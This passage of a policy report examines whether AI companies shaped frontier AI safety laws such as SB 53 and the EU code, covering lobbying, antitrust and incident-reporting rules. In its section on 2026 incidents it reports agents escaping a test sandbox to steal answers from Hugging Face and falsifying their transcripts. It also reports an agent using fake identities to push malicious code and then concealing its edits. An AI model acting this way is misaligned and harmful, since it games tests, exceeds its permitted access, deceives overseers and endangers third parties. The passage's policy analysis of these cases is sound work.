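SB 53 is the hardest case to judge. It has no stopping rule, which suits the companies. But calling this capture requires showing that the public would have been better off with one and that the companies got it left out. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave Scott Wiener a good reason to leave the rule out of the new bill. If the companies' opposition caused that veto, they may have weakened SB 53 a year in advance, but the public record can't confirm this.

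### Lobbying totals and sponsored trips

Spending figures are the most common evidence of influence in news reports. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of a watchdog group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

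These figures show that the companies increasingly care about what Washington does, but they don't show what the companies asked for. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports and Nvidia wanted looser ones, so the combined total includes money that the two spent working against each other. The rise may also be partly a response to new bills, since a company needs more lobbyists when Congress is considering more laws that affect it.

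Money from the AI industry has gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have backed a super PAC (a campaign group that can spend without limit) that opposed Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". None of this campaign money counts as lobbying, so lobbying totals also leave out much of what the companies spend on politics.

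Counts of lobbyists and meetings are better evidence of who gets heard. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and companies or their associations took part in 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI. With an imbalance like that, officials may never hear a good objection, even if every company is honest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant companies that have it and also have a stake in the result.

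Sponsored trips provide the same kind of access. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026. The three-day visit included tours, dinners and briefings, and the aides met executives from companies such as Dell, Google and Nvidia. Four days after they returned, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws, as the industry wanted.

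The timing of the trip is weaker evidence of capture than it seems, because the draft was 269 pages long and its drafters must have written nearly all of it beforehand. The trip could have affected later revisions, and it is the sort of contact Kwak worried about. But Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrode stronger state laws, although the companies were lobbying for the opposite.

### The accusers' interests

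People who allege capture often also have something to gain. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to argue that some AI companies were exaggerating the dangers to get protection from competition. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups and led a large investment in the French developer Mistral that December. Yann LeCun, who accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" that year, was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open models that a licensing system might have restricted.

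Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere. They also cite research on Boston, where claims that taxi companies had captured their regulator helped justify deregulating the market as ride-hailing services moved in. An accusation of capture can therefore be a lobbying tactic. Andreessen and LeCun may still have been right, and both had argued for open technology for years, but the tests of the labs' sincerity apply to them too.

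One version of the argument doesn't depend on the labs' motives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because so many groups could capture it. It notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens might have stronger reasons to try. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to almost any regulator of an important technology.

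### When a call to slow down looks like collusion

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treated the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as an illegal agreement among competitors. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, much as if they had agreed to raise prices.

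The same statements can look like a sincere warning, an attempt to capture regulators or evidence of a cartel. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. It is unusual for a cartel to ask openly for permission, but a cartel would also benefit from a waiver.

American law makes it much safer for AI labs to ask for regulation than to agree privately to slow down. In the 1950s a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and made some of the material look as if it came from independent groups. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not forbid this, even if the railroads aimed to destroy a competitor, because they were trying to influence legislation. A joint appeal to Congress by the labs would probably have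 the same protection, but a private deal to delay their models would not, even if they had good reasons for it.

Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, so the subscribers will need evidence of what the companies said to each other. If the case gets far enough for the two sides to exchange documents, those could include recent private messages about regulation, which the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit mostly lack.

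## Did the companies' influence improve or distort safety policy?

Evidence about the companies' motives can't settle whether they made safety policy better or worse, because a company can propose a good rule for selfish reasons or a bad one sincerely. Suppose a lab supports a security standard mainly because smaller rivals will struggle to pay for it. The standard may still stop criminals from stealing a dangerous model. Or an executive might honestly believe that reports of minor incidents would overwhelm officials with paperwork, and persuade legislators to require a report only after someone has been hurt. Officials would then learn nothing from near misses.

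### Better or worse than what?

Whether the companies improved or distorted safety policy depends on what governments would have done without them, which nobody knows. Governments might have done almost nothing about frontier models. Congress has still not passed a law on them, and California's legislators started from frameworks that companies had already written. Even a weak law is probably an improvement over no law.

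Governments might instead have regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring software, rather than the underlying models, as the European Commission proposed in 2021. Alternatively, California might have enacted SB 1047, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. SB 53 looks weaker than that bill.

This is hard to judge partly because the companies supplied ideas and also lobbied to soften the laws that used them. The ideas could have improved safety policy even if the lobbying harmed it.

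The best available way to judge the companies' influence is to compare policy with what independent experts wanted at the time. In California, their views appear in the report by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), whose contributors wrote as independent scholars and not for their institutions. The report recommended public disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. But the report is not fully independent of the companies, because a passage of it quoted by the California State Senate relies partly on the labs' own reporting for its evidence of "concerning capability jumps".

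Other experts wanted a different approach. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* complains that the US government had been persuaded to regulate "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". Such critics could argue that a working group on frontier models had accepted the companies' choice of subject before it started.

### The case for improvement

By early 2024, Britain and the United States had government bodies to test frontier models. The American one proved useful even to an administration that had little sympathy for it. When the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Less than a year later, the same body was to handle the administration's reviews of new models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer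 moment*. Without it, officials would have had to hire and train a testing team when they were already worried about Anthropic's Mythos.

The companies deserve only some of the credit, since the British taskforce existed before the July 2023 paper on frontier AI. But framing the issue around frontier AI may have helped turn the taskforce into a testing body.

Disclosure duties probably came sooner too. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Legislators can act faster when they require something companies already do. Incident reporting is a weaker example of the companies' influence, because aviation and other industries had it long before AI labs existed.

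The shared vocabulary helped officials in different places compare their rules. It also made it easier for one state to copy another's definition, which is useful only if the definition is good.

A theoretical argument also supports putting duties on the companies that train the models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study one company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a specialised use. In this analysis, a weak safety standard for the second company alone can make the technology less safe than no standard at all. This could happen, for example, if the first company does less safety work because it knows the second will have to make up the difference. Appropriate standards for both companies can improve safety and performance.

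The argument rests on a mathematical model, not evidence about real companies. Still, it supports the frontier framing over the main alternative that other companies promoted, which was to focus the rules on how people use AI. IBM, Google and Microsoft had all argued for that approach at some point.

### The case for distortion

SB 53 became weaker in its last months. In July 2025, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, the attorney general would have been able to update the definition of a large developer. Under the final law, a state department can only recommend changes. A second California Assembly analysis, from September, lists more concessions:

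- Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They let companies keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, and send the state confidential summaries instead.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. The public record doesn't connect each change with a company. But all four changes made the law easier on developers, and most of them gave outsiders less information, although the working group had recommended giving them more.

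In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make the more general criticism that safety work itself can hold off regulation. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. In the early 2000s, the makers of file-sharing programs tried to design their software to avoid copyright law, whereas lobbyists try to change laws. Yew and Judge argue that technical safety practices can also change the law, by steering officials towards voluntary standards.

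Yew and Judge's main example is testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous, which makes voluntary promises based on them look sufficient. They also call the science of testing immature, which makes binding rules look premature. More research makes the tests more credible and the voluntary promises more attractive. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 comment on SB 1047 that the field's newness was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and a similar argument from OpenAI in 2023.

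The two claims are in tension, because a test that is too unreliable for a law is also a shaky basis for deciding that a model is safe to release. But they don't contradict each other, because a company can usually replace a bad test faster than a legislature can amend a law. Yew and Judge say they aren't claiming that the safety practices don't work. Their paper shows how such practices could weaken regulation, but doesn't measure whether they did.

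Later events support only part of the argument. Voluntary frameworks didn't prevent binding law, since California made them compulsory in September 2025. But the companies still write their own frameworks, which is close to the self-governance that worried Yew and Judge.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial as one of several attempts to set the subject aside. Even accurate warnings from the labs could have harmed policy if the critics were right.

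Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total:

- February: 3,000 Americans
- May: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons
- June: 4,800 Americans

In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how much those outcomes would matter.

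The table shows the main effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
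| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction, but it narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Together, these results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, although years of such coverage could have a different effect.

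The survey evidence is much weaker evidence about legislators. A survey participant can rate two dangers higher at the same time, but a committee that spends four of its ten hearing days on catastrophe has six left for everything else, however worried its members are about discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

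The evidence from institutions is mixed. The British AI Security Institute stopped monitoring misinformation and bias in 2025, and the drafters of the European code dropped large-scale discrimination from its list of dangers. Both changes fit the critics' account. But Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

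Researchers don't seem to have abandoned present harms for catastrophic ones either. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for keywords. The most common safety topics were misinformation, factual errors, discrimination and hate speech, ahead of malicious uses such as hacking and biological weapons. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to cognitive or mental health, such as addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills. Researchers have neglected those threats, but mostly in favour of other present harms.

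Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies prioritize risks already covered by law, though they say their explanations rest heavily on their own perceptions. If they are right, a law that covers only catastrophic risks could eventually narrow research as well.

### Did the new laws cover the incidents of 2026?

Several incidents in 2026 tested the laws in practice. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. Some safety filters were off, and the agents had no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that about 1,200 agents were involved and 700 of them took part in the attack.

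California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in identical words. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared that definition with what was then known about the break-in. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

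Deception now looks easier to establish than it did in July, because LawAI says some agents falsified their own transcripts. The increase in catastrophic risk is still hard to prove. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further, saying the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. That seems too strong, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A simpler obstacle is that SB 53 requires reports only about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and public data don't show whether the unreleased model passed that threshold.

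A second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times using several models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

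In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

This case falls outside the state definition more clearly than the Hugging Face break-in does, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived a stranger rather than its developer. Yet AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A reporting system limited to incidents that cause harm would miss this kind of warning.

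European law came closer. It requires developers to report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. The definition covers serious harm to property, which usually means physical objects. The Commission therefore says in its guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches count too, and the code of practice says much the same. Neither document is binding, but under their interpretation OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

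| Incident | State definition | EU duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May: OpenAI agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal credentials | Probably not covered | Unclear | OpenAI didn't report it to the EU's AI Office |
| Hugging Face, July | Unclear, arguably not covered | Probably covered | OpenAI disclosed it publicly and reported it to the AI Office |
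| AISI's test, July | Almost certainly not covered | Doubtful, because the main attack failed | AISI disclosed it |

Older law may have been more useful. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that British and European data protection rules apply to a personal data breach even without a human attacker. The rules help only if personal data were involved, but they don't require anyone to prove deception or estimate the risk of catastrophe.

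The bills that legislators gave up would probably have done better too. SB 1047, and the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, so a report wasn't certain. Three leading companies opposed SB 1047, and New York then adopted California's weaker definition. Among the changes described here, this is the clearest case of company lobbying helping to produce a worse safety rule.

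### Early evidence on compliance

Compliance with SB 53 is difficult to verify. Before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law included no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Incident reports to the state are confidential, and the public gets only an annual summary. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier labs that had publicly disclosed containment failures by late July, though others may have had failures they did not disclose.

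California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The lawsuit shows that California is willing to act, but it is weak evidence that SB 53 works, because the state also has older laws against misleading the public.

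The state's politicians have mostly conceded that the law was too narrow. Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The same month, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new rules, including the "kill switch" idea from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

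The European evidence consists mainly of one company's reports. OpenAI, which signed the code, reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the RubyGems incident. It hasn't said whether it reported a third incident, a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the uneven reporting. The Hugging Face report is a fairly easy test of compliance, because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. A better test would be a serious incident that only the developer knew about.

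### Judging the ideas separately

The category "frontier AI" is fairly well justified. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that people had often dismissed researchers' warnings about such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist. Models from two leading labs have since attacked outside systems without instructions to do so. These attacks fall far short of human extinction, but they are evidence against Jack Stilgoe's 2023 description of the risks on the Bletchley agenda as "mostly imaginary". The main fault in the resulting laws is that they do too little to address models before release, when developers may be running them with fewer safeguards.

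Government testing is the best argument that the frontier framing improved policy. AISI found behaviour it had never seen before and published the details, although Yew and Judge cite earlier reporting that it often keeps its results secret. AISI also helped to cause the incident by not reconsidering open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, three days before its security team noticed anything. A testing institute needs outside checks too, and AISI has said it intends to have METR review the incident.

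Compute thresholds are better for choosing which companies to regulate than for choosing which incidents matter. LawAI suggests that once a company counts as a frontier developer, it should have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, whatever their training compute. That would still exempt small developers and make the choice of 10²⁶ operations as the threshold less important.

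Compulsory safety frameworks are better than voluntary ones, but SB 53 falls short of what the California working group wanted because it doesn't require an outside check. OpenAI had a safety framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face. An independent auditor could have established whether the company had followed the framework, and whether the framework adequately covered containing models during tests.

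Licensing remains untested. A licence needed only for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which relied mainly on a model that OpenAI said it didn't intend to release. A licence for training or internal testing might have prevented it, if it had required better containment. Altman's 2023 proposal was broad enough to include such a licence, but neither he nor the senators worked out the details.

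The harm requirements worked worst. They are a poor condition for reporting incidents to the state, though they may be reasonable for planning. LawAI recommends listing events that a developer can observe directly, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, and requiring developers to report them whether or not anyone was hurt. In his September order, Newsom asked officials to recommend a new definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.
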